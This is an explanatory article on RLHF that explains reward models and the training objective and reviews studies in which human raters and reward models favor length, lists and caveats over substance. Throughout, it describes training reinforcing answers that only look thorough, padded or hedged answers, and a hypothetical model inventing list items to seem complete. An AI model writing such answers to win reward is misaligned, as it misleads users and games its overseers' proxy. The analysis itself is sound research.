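# Why reward-model scores and human ratings diverge on thoroughness, and which answers training reinforces as a result

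## How does a human rating become a reward?

Companies train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers that a model has written, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those comparisons, and the chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training affects how long the answers are, how often they use lists, and how many warnings they include. An answer can look thorough without being thorough, and if raters or the reward model score it highly for that appearance, training will produce more answers that look thorough, whether or not they are.

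RLHF is now one stage among several. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a model's initial training on web text into three kinds: imitation of example answers, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF is the dominant method for tuning on preferences. Automatic checking has taken over much of the rest, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey of the same title, point out that a checker can confirm a sum or run a program but cannot assess helpfulness, tone or style. Developers still depend on someone's judgement to decide how much a model should say and how cautiously it should say it.

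### From comparisons to scores

The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but did not reliably do what a user asked. It hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the next stage of training uses these pairs.

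Liu and colleagues describe a pair of answers from PRISM, a public collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma." GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and added that political positions change and that it is good to check current sources. The rater chose GPT-4's answer. It had the right name, but it was also about sixteen times as long and included a caveat, and the label records only which answer won.

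A reward model turns such labels into numbers. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model: they take off the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. That number means nothing until training ties it to the raters' choices. The tie is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

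P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater will choose A is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 2, it is 88%. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose A.

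The reward model starts with arbitrary scores. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the model's internal weights to raise that probability. (In the usual notation, it minimises −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ), averaged over all pairs.) The adjustment is large when the loser scored higher and small when the winner already scored much higher. A large model can overfit, learning the particular pairs too closely and predicting new ones worse. Lambert writes that developers therefore most often go through the data only once. Ouyang and colleagues found that even one pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs together, since each answer then came up several times. They got better predictions by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step. The trained model is meant to give high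 scores to answers that resemble many winners, including answers that no rater saw. Liu and colleagues note that when the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting the model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two answers. Any feature that separates winners from losers can receive a weight, whatever the reason for the difference.

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) builds part of its argument on this point. A score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, such as being 1 higher than a score of 2.

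In InstructGPT, two raters agreed on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with 70%. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have. But accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are random or consistently favor one kind of answer, and these two kinds of error affect training very differently.

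### From scores to a changed model

The last stage needs no raters. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore add a charge for straying from the reference policy, the version of the model from which training began, and the full objective becomes:

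maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score of the answers y that the policy π writes to prompts x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π₀. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

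The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gives each answer by e raised to the power of score over β, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the reference policy would never write still has zero probability. Every other answer becomes more or less likely depending on its score, and the effect is exponential.

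Suppose the reference policy writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference means raters prefer B about 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B over A by e^5, or about 148, so B makes up about 94% of the trained policy's answers. The reward model in this example matches the raters' odds exactly. The stronger preference for B comes from the training objective, which raises those odds to the power of 1/β before multiplying the reference policy's odds by them. At β = 1, the raters' odds would be applied unchanged.

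Real training runs only approximate this optimum, and the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically but produce different policies, because the gaps between scores are larger in one than in the other.

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each step and needs an extra model to estimate the expected reward. Several alternatives are now common. In best-of-n selection, which involves no training, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which rearranges the exact solution so that the policy can learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model.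 *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), recent pipelines often use such group methods. Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks.

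### Four quantities and where they part

Discussions of "human preferences" in this field tend to conflate four things. The first is people's stated preference, or what they say they want in general terms, such as accurate and concise answers. The second is what they rate highly when shown two concrete answers, which economists would call their revealed preference. The third is what the reward model scores highly. The fourth is how good the answer is, meaning how well it serves the person who asked. The pipeline never measures the fourth, which Liu and colleagues call a "true but unobserved utility". The learned score is a stand-in for it.

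People's stated priorities can differ from their ratings because they give the two in response to different questions and under different conditions. The rater has limited time, may not know the subject, and is usually not the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters might misread what a user intended. While collecting training data, they also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They knowingly trained the model on ratings that followed a different order of priorities from their own, because the alternative required design decisions that they preferred to leave for later.

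A reward model's score can differ from a human rating because the model is a statistical fit to a finite set of noisy choices, with no access to the raters' reasons. In the South African example, correctness, length and the caveat all favor the same answer, so only other pairs, in which those features favor different answers, can show how much each one counted. Where such pairs are scarce, many different weightings fit the data about equally well. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models weigh length and several other features differently from people.

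The remaining gap is between a reward model's scores on ordinary answers and its scores on the answers that training produces. Developers test a reward model on comparisons much like those it learned from. Training then reinforces high-scoring answers, which include both good answers and ones the reward model overrates. Stronger optimization produces more overrated answers, including some of a kind that was rare or absent in the original data, so good accuracy on the old answers guarantees little about the new ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap. One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons still came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

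### Thoroughness and its appearance

Take the question of whether 91 is a prime number. Here is one answer:

> No. 91 is 7 times 13. A prime number has no whole-number divisors except 1 and itself.

And here is another:

> Prime numbers are a fascinating topic with applications in cryptography, computer science and number theory. There are several things to consider when deciding whether 91 is prime:
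>
> - Is it even? No, 91 is odd.
> - Do its digits add up to a multiple of 3? No, they add up to 10.
> - Does it end in 0 or 5? No.
> - Related ideas worth exploring include composite numbers, twin primes and Mersenne primes.
>
> Taking all of this into account, 91 does not appear to be a prime number, though you may wish to confirm this with a reliable source.

The short answer is thorough because it correctly covers what the question needs, which is a verdict and the factors that prove it. The long answer reaches the same verdict but names no divisor. None of its three tests finds one, so a reader who followed them would, if anything, guess that 91 is prime. The long answer has apparent thoroughness, meaning the visible signs of coverage, such as length, lists and many named items, whether or not the substance is there. Its closing advice is a minor example of safe-looking framing, meaning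 caveats, disclaimers, referrals and refusals that signal caution, whether or not they reduce any harm.

"Whether or not" matters in both definitions because the signs of thoroughness often accompany the substance. Lambert prints two replies to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence from an early language model. The other has headings, a numbered list and bullet points. He presents the second as the richer answer, which is fair to some extent, since it includes advice on morning light and on what to do when lying awake that the first lacks. He also argues that presentation affects how well people learn from an answer, which would make some formatting part of the answer's quality. A rater who leans towards the longer of two answers will often be right. Problems arise with simple questions like the one about 91, and they were noticed early. Ouyang and colleagues listed long,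 hedging answers to such questions among the faults that remained in InstructGPT.

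## What do people say they want from an answer, and what do they rate highly?

Participants in PRISM, the collection that contains the South African example, filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI models before they rated any answers, so their stated preferences can be compared directly with their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made this comparison in a working paper, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They found that length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not cover, were among the features most strongly associated with ratings. Whether people's stated priorities predicted their ratings depended on how the researchers measured qualities such as being factual.

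PRISM collected its data in late 2023 from paid online workers. Each participant first set sliders from 0 to 100 to show how much various qualities mattered. Every item began "It is important that an AI language model" and ended with a phrase such as "produces factual and informative responses". Of the seven qualities Chen and colleagues used, helpfulness had the highest average (89.6), followed by factuality (88.7), good writing (86.8), safety (80.5), coverage of several viewpoints (76.0), creativity (69.8) and agreement with the participant's own values (54.2).

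The participants then held a median of six conversations each. They started each with their own prompt, on any subject they liked, on their values, or on something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 participants. They left out answers of one or two words, such as "Jacob Zuma."

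### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A simple correlation between length and rating would be misleading. Someone who asks for an explanation of inflation gets longer answers than someone who asks for the capital of Peru, and may like them more for reasons that have nothing to do with length. Some people also rate everything highly. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing only the answers that one person received to one prompt. Their regression has this form:

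rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ + π + ε

The constant α is different for each conversation and accounts for whatever the answers in that conversation have in common, including the question and the person rating them. The x's are twelve features of the answer's text, and each β is the weight on one feature. Each of the 21 chat models has a constant μ, each position on the screen has a constant π, and ε is the error. Some models may write answers that are both longer and better than those of other models, so without μ the length weight would include part of the effect of a model's general quality.

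The researchers measured each feature relative to the average for the same prompt, in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers to the same prompt typically differ. For length they used the logarithm of the word count, so going from 40 words to 80 counts as much as going from 80 to 160. The weights below are in rating points per standard deviation.

| Feature | What the researchers measured | Survey item it stands for | Weight |
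|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words (logarithm) | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | Phrases such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | List, heading and bold lines | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of defects such as broken-off endings | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
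| Similarity to self-description | Similarity in meaning between answer and the participant's account of themselves | Reflects my values | +0.83 |
| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "others argue" | Multiple viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | Factual and informative | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | Emotional tone of the wording | None | +0.19 |
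| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" | None | +0.09 |
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | Creative and inspiring | −0.07 |
| Caution markers | Phrases such as "be careful" | Safe, does not risk harm | +0.05 |

The survey did not cover three of the four features with the largest weights: length, refusal or disclaimer language, and lists and headings. Caution markers, the text measure for safety, had a weight close to zero, although participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average.

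These weights are small compared with the full spread of the ratings. In the median conversation, the best-rated answer scored 52 points more than the worst. Which chat model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised that to 25.6%. The regression therefore left most of people's preference for one answer over another unexplained. Adding only the five features with no survey item raised the share explained from 19.5% to 23.1%, slightly more than the 22.6% reached by adding only the seven features with one.

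The length weight is also only an association. Nobody varied the length of an answer while keeping its content the same, so people may have preferred a longer answer for a fact or a reason that the shorter one lacked. This is especially likely in PRISM because its answers were so short. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same participants, explains that the original team told the models to stay under 50 words to limit the influence of length and reduce the burden on raters. The median answer in Chen and colleagues' sample had 57 words. At that length, one more sentence can easily make an answer useful, and a person who prefers 80 words to 40 may not prefer 800 to 400. The limit on output also cut off 12.9% of the answers in mid-sentence. The coherence measure counts a broken-off ending as a defect, so its weight partly reflects annoyance at these cut-offs.

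A second comparison comes closer to holding quality constant. After the first turn, participants continued with the model they had rated highest, and at each later turn they rated two answers from that model to the same message. Length still had a weight of 1.84 points, relevance 1.12 and refusal language −0.81. The association with length therefore doesn't come only from differences between models, although one of the two answers might still have contained more than the other. The weights from the first turn predicted the preferred answer in only 54.8% of these later pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

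The length weight also varied with the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Some of this variation looks sensible because a disputed question or a detailed request often needs a fuller answer, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole 5.56 points as rater error.

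### Do people's priorities predict their ratings?

The average weights can't show whether people know what they want, so Chen and colleagues had to find out whether people with different priorities rate answers differently. Suppose one participant puts safety far above everything else and another puts it last. If both know their own preferences, and caution phrases are a fair measure of safety, the first participant's ratings should rise more with caution phrases than the second's.

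To test this, the researchers let the weight on each text measure depend on the person:

weight of person i on feature k = βₖ + γₖ × Sᵢₖ

Sᵢₖ is the importance that person i gave to the matching quality in the survey. Many participants set most of their sliders near the top, so the researchers subtracted each person's average and divided by that person's spread. This left only relative priorities, such as caring more about safety than about creativity. The number γₖ is how much the weight changes when the relative priority rises by one standard deviation. If people's ratings follow their stated priorities, γₖ should be positive.

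Averaged over the seven qualities, γ was 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25 (p = 0.30). The data are consistent with no relationship, and even the top of the interval is small compared with the average weight of 3.69 on relevance. When Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned the survey answers among participants 1,000 times, the correct assignment did not do reliably better than the random ones. Helpfulness was a partial exception. People who rated it as more important put more weight on relevance to the prompt, but after correction for the number of tests, this result held for only one of the three ways of expressing importance.

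People may lack insight into their own preferences, but the result could also come from the test's crude text measures. Informational density is a count of numbers and capitalized words, so an answer full of wrong dates gets a high score. A participant could care a great deal about facts, rate the answers that seemed most factual highly, and still show no extra weight on informational density.

Chen and colleagues could check this because, after each conversation, PRISM's participants had rated the first answer they chose on the same seven qualities. Informational density was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer (a standardized association of 0.01, where 0 means none), and caution phrases were almost unrelated to how safe they found it (−0.01). Only coherence and viewpoint phrases clearly matched the impressions they were meant to capture. Length was not intended to measure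 factuality, but it was more strongly associated with perceived factuality (0.09) than informational density was.

The researchers therefore measured the seven qualities again, using other people's impressions. They split the participants at random into two halves. From the first half, they calculated how factual, safe and helpful people had found each of the 21 models, and did the same for the other four qualities. In the second half, people who put factuality first gave higher ratings to the models that the first half had found factual, and the same pattern held on average across the seven qualities. The average γ was 0.85 points (p < 0.001) for these impression-based profiles and 0.00 for the text measures in the same joint regression. Chen and colleagues also tried a blend of all twelve text features, weighted to predict people's impressions, which gave a γ of 0.33.

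Participants who put a quality first favored models with a reputation for that particular quality, beyond any general preference for better models. Such a general preference could have explained the result, because some models were better than others overall and the 21 models' average scores on the different qualities were very highly correlated (0.92). To check, the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with the models' scores for creativity. The effect fell to −0.06 on average, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when they tested the profiles on their own.

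The gap between what people say they want and what they rate highly therefore depends on how researchers measure the qualities people ask for. Stated priorities seem to have no bearing on ratings when researchers count words and phrases, but they have a clear one when researchers use other people's impressions. Part of the difference is probably due to noise. A model's profile averages many people's impressions, while a count of words in a single answer is an unreliable guide to its quality, and measurement errors tend to pull this kind of estimate towards zero. Part of it also seems to come from what people mean by their survey answers. Someone who asks for factual answers wants answers that they will find factual, and they judge this by reading, using whatever cues the text offers.

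Neither measure captures accuracy, because nobody checked the facts in the 29,347 answers. The profiles describe which models people found factual, and those may not be the models that were factual. The evidence shows that people favor answers they perceive as meeting their priorities, but not whether those answers actually meet them.

### What people say about length

The survey had no question about length, but participants could mention it in written comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests about length in these comments, such as "too wordy" or "more detail". By this count, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers, and 24% asked at least once for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher. When an independent coder read a sample of the comments, the rules had detected only about a fifth of the requests, and about a quarter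 of the comments they flagged contained no such request. The median answer had 57 words, so it is unsurprising that more people wanted longer answers than shorter ones.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. For each standard deviation towards asking for shorter answers, the length weight was 0.78 points lower. The figure was 0.68 when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so the relationship doesn't depend on people commenting on ratings they had already given. Puzzlingly, comments on a conversation had no detectable relationship with the length weight in that same conversation.

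People's relative priorities over the seven qualities gave no detectable information about how much weight they gave length, either alone or alongside the requests. People who put factuality first gave length about the same weight as everyone else. The raw slider positions did add some information, mainly because participants who attached great importance to their own values gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues had not predicted this result, and it should be confirmed in a second dataset before anyone relies on it. They suggest that developers ask people directly about length and other visible features. PRISM had no such questions, so it can't show how well the answers would predict ratings.

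Asking raters for their reasons would not have revealed the role of length either. PRISM's participants also rated how much each quality had mattered when they chose their preferred answer. These ratings were strongly associated with their impressions of the answer (a standardized association of 0.55) but barely with how much longer it was than the others (0.045 at most). A person who says they chose an answer because it was informative may be describing their impression honestly, even if length helped create it. To learn whether its raters favor long answers, an organization therefore has to measure the answers as well as read the raters' explanations.

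People also seem to differ in how much they favor length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average length weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would give length a negative weight, but identifying those people is much harder. When the researchers estimated each person's length weight separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only about 0.02. Simulations that included real differences between people gave similarly low correlations, because six conversations contain too little information about any one person.

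Chen and colleagues built a model of the average rater from the features of the answers, and it put 65.8% of pairs from new conversations in the right order. They then tried to personalize it by adding various kinds of information about each person. Comments from the person's other conversations gave the largest improvement that they could distinguish from zero, 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities gave no detectable improvement in any of the four ways the researchers used them. Replacing the original model with a more flexible one that used no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points. With histories this short, a developer gains more from a better model of the average rater than from learning what each person says they want. But a model that predicts ratings more accurately will also reproduce any preference for length in those ratings.

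### Do stated preferences change, or are they hard to put into words?

Stated preferences might fail to predict ratings because people change their minds. Kirk and colleagues found little sign of this over two years. In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. The share who used AI models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet when participants saw the statement of preferences they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still applied. (Agreeing with one's own old statement takes little effort, and almost half of them did make some edits.)

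The participants then talked with four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. One was the standard version, one was trained further on the pooled PRISM ratings, and a third was trained on both the pooled ratings and the participant's own. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. For some people this description covered only facts such as age and employment, while for others it included a summary of their stated preferences and past ratings.

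After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the personally trained model in 31.8% of trials, the model trained on pooled ratings in 28.5%, the standard model in 22.0% and the model given a written description of the user in 17.7%. Personal ratings added little to pooled ones, which agrees with the small gains Chen and colleagues found from personal information. Surprisingly, answers were less popular when the model had a description of the user than when it had none. Length accounted for much of this difference. First answers averaged 262 characters from the model with the description, 306 from the standard model and 355 from the two trained on ratings. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose the answer. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the written description's disadvantage in choices and rankings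 was no longer statistically significant.

Participants favored more specific answers as well as longer ones. Kirk and colleagues had another language model score the answers for several traits, including specificity, meaning concrete content that fits the user's situation. With length held fixed, specificity was the strongest predictor of the ratings among these traits. One more point on its ten-point scale was associated with 4.9 more rating points out of 100. These answers were again only about 50 or 60 words long, so the experiment has the same limit as the original data.

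Stated preferences and choices are also weakly related where length can hardly be the cause. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then had each of them choose between 100 pairs of short literary texts. Most pairs consisted of two human-written extracts of 150 words each. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy. The survey answers contained some relevant information, but adding them did not reliably improve on predictions from the reader's choices alone.

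What people say they want may differ from what they rate highly partly because they find it hard to describe their preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 Americans to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, predicted 74% of a person's later choices from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions. When an AI model wrote the instructions, the predictions were about as good as those from the choices, so written instructions can hold the necessary information, but people find it hard to write them. Participants were also poor judges of which method worked better for them. The difference between the methods was only three percentage points, and choosing a lottery is much simpler than rating an answer, so the result is better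 evidence that people struggle to describe their preferences than that their descriptions are worthless.

### Votes on longer answers

PRISM's answers were short, so they don't settle whether people still favor length when answers can be as long as the model makes them. Chatbot Arena, a public website with a very different group of users, provides evidence on this. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, which gives each model a single strength score. A model can therefore rank higher because its content is better or because voters like its style.

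Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published the analysis in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the formula. With length alone, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B become:

(strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

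The division turns the difference in length into a proportion. An answer of 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differs from one of 500 by 0.02 on this scale, while an answer of 40 differs from one of 20 by 0.33. The full version includes similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The regression estimates the style weights and the model strengths together, so each model's strength estimates how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

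Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting mattered less. Correcting for style also changed the model ranking. The smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of difficult prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first.

Li and colleagues warn that this analysis is also observational. If setting out the steps makes an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better, the length term includes some of the effect of the better reasoning. The corrected ranking may then penalize models whose answers are longer because they contain more substance. Still, the association with length also appeared in the Arena, where voters asked their own questions and read answers of ordinary length.

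The site, now called Arena, still publishes a style-controlled ranking of text models. In 2026, Hugging Face user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that one of Arena's top ten models was missing from the published file, and a member of Arena's staff updated it by hand. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that corrects for response length, formatting and loading time. These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the votes still trains it on whatever preference for length they contain.

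There is less evidence for current models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers in a pair, one with access to stored information about the user and one without. A regression on the 291 pairs in which people had a clear preference gave the largest weights to headings (0.646) and relative length (0.571), compared with 0.386 for the relevance of the stored information. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length multiplied the odds that an answer was preferred by about 1.8.

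The sample is small, and the researchers picked pairs in which the stored information had changed the answer substantially. Longer answers also tend to have more headings, and 291 pairs are too few to separate the effects of length and headings with any precision. The apparent importance of headings here differs from the Arena analysis, in which formatting mattered much less than length. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of them, which limits how accurately a survey or a reward model could predict any single choice.

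## Why does a longer answer look better to a rater?

A rater can see how long an answer is, how many items it lists and how confident it sounds, but not whether it is factual or complete. To judge that, the rater has to know the subject, look things up, or guess from what is visible. Psychologists have used the lens model to describe this kind of guessing since the 1950s, and Chen and colleagues use it to interpret their results. In this model, a judge infers a hidden quality from visible cues, which may be good or poor guides to it.

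Suppose a tenant asks which documents a landlord must provide before a lease begins. One answer lists five documents and another lists nine. A rater who doesn't know the law can't tell which list is right, but incomplete lists are usually shorter than complete ones, so it is reasonable to guess that the longer list is better. That guess is wrong if the model invented four of the nine documents.

How well a rater does by judging quality from length depends on how closely length follows quality and how closely the ratings follow length. In the simplest case, where ratings depend on quality only through length and both relationships are linear, the correlation between ratings and quality is the product of the other two correlations. If ratings correlate with length at 0.6 and length correlates with quality at 0.3, ratings correlate with quality at only 0.18. The same rater would reach 0.54 on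 answers whose length correlated with quality at 0.9, so whether it is sensible to rely on length depends on the answers.

Raters may give length so much weight for three reasons. Longer answers may contain more of what people want. In that case, the preference should disappear when the extra words add nothing and be weaker for questions that need only a short reply. Raters may also rely on cues because checking an answer takes too much effort. If so, easily visible faults should lower ratings more than faults that take research to find, and citations should raise ratings even when they support nothing. Finally, a good overall impression may raise every specific rating, including ratings of qualities unrelated to what made the impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. All three could affect the same rater at once.

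### How much of it is a preference for information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They propose that

perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that an evaluator will accept the answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure with conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. A probability and an entropy have no common unit, so the formula is best read as a claim that two separate things influence the evaluator.

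To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts under various instructions. GPT-4 also judged each new answer against its normal one, so a win rate of 50% meant no preference. Answers that repeated the normal text three times won less than half the time, and answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly. Detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal answers beat concise ones. The judge therefore had no preference for sheer word count. The experiment doesn't rule out a preference for apparent coverage, though, because text pasted three times looks like a malfunction, while a list of nine plausible documents looks like careful work.

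Human evaluators also preferred the detailed answers, choosing them over the standard GPT-4 answers 61.6% of the time and choosing the concise ones only 10.8% of the time. When Hu and colleagues replaced the standard answers with GPT-4 answers from the same length band, the figures became 56.0% and 29.6%. Matching for length thus moved both figures about halfway to 50%. That shift could reflect a preference for length or for the information that comes with it, since information mass rose with word count and answers matched on one were largely matched on the other. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from something other than length, although the bands were 200 words wide, so a 40-word answer could still be compared with a 190-word one.

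People also seem to tire of length at some point. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters scored longer answers higher until repetition became a problem.

There is some evidence that users notice information even when they can't see citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied a section of Chatbot Arena in which users compare models that can search the web. In a side experiment, they entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Arena both with and without search, and hid the citations. Voters were about evenly split overall, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without and 245 ties, but they preferred the version with search for factual lookups. Its answers typically contained more exact dates, names and statistics. These details are useful to someone looking up a fact, but they also make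 an answer look well informed, so the result doesn't fully show which of the two voters were responding to.

Length is at best a rough guide to useful content. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorted the content of language models' answers into categories and found that about 18% was irrelevant and another 5% was conversational filler. Additional information made up 21% and explanations 11.5%, and the researchers judged that both could be cut when a concise answer was enough. Newer models in the sample, such as Llama 3.1, produced more of both than older ones such as GPT-3.5. Whether a reader benefits from this extra material depends on what they asked.

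### The right length depends on the question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that a preference for longer answers is sometimes justified. They write that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one. In a collection of online questions and answers, they found that the correlation between human ratings and length varied across topics such as academic life, baking and legal advice.

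They also tested what happens when a reward model does not account for this variation. An ordinary reward model predicted 62.2% of human choices between answers in WebGPT, an OpenAI collection of answers to open-ended questions. Two methods that suppressed the influence of length for all questions reduced accuracy to 59.1% and 57.9%. An adaptive method, which varied the influence of length with the question, reached 63.2%.

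Length helped predict people's choices, but it would do so whether raters were misled by length or valued the extra content, so this doesn't show that the choices were good. Bu and colleagues also divided their comparisons into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without asking anyone to judge independently how long an answer each question needed. Their warning against correcting for length uniformly is persuasive, but the experiment can't show how much of the preference for length is justified.

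Votes in Search Arena show a similar dependence on the question. Miroyan and colleagues added length to the Bradley-Terry formula, as the earlier analysis of Chatbot Arena did, and estimated a length weight of 0.334 across 12,652 votes. For factual lookups, the weight was 0.156. Models also gave shorter answers to lookups, averaging 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. The voters had asked these questions themselves, so they were in a good position to know how much detail they wanted. If they wanted information, we would expect length to matter less for lookups, as it did. Yet the weight was still positive for lookups. Some users may have welcomed context around the fact, and others may have taken the extra text as a sign that the fact was right.

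### When checking is too much work

Raters can see some faults at a glance but would have to do research to find others. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by four language models. The texts summarized news, described products or explained how to do things. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and that factual errors and misrepresentations of material the user had supplied had much smaller effects.

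The workers agreed with one another far more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Unreliable marks make an effect look smaller than it is, which may partly explain the low weight on factual errors. But the workers also had too little time to check facts. Their instructions were to use Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both texts for every type of error.

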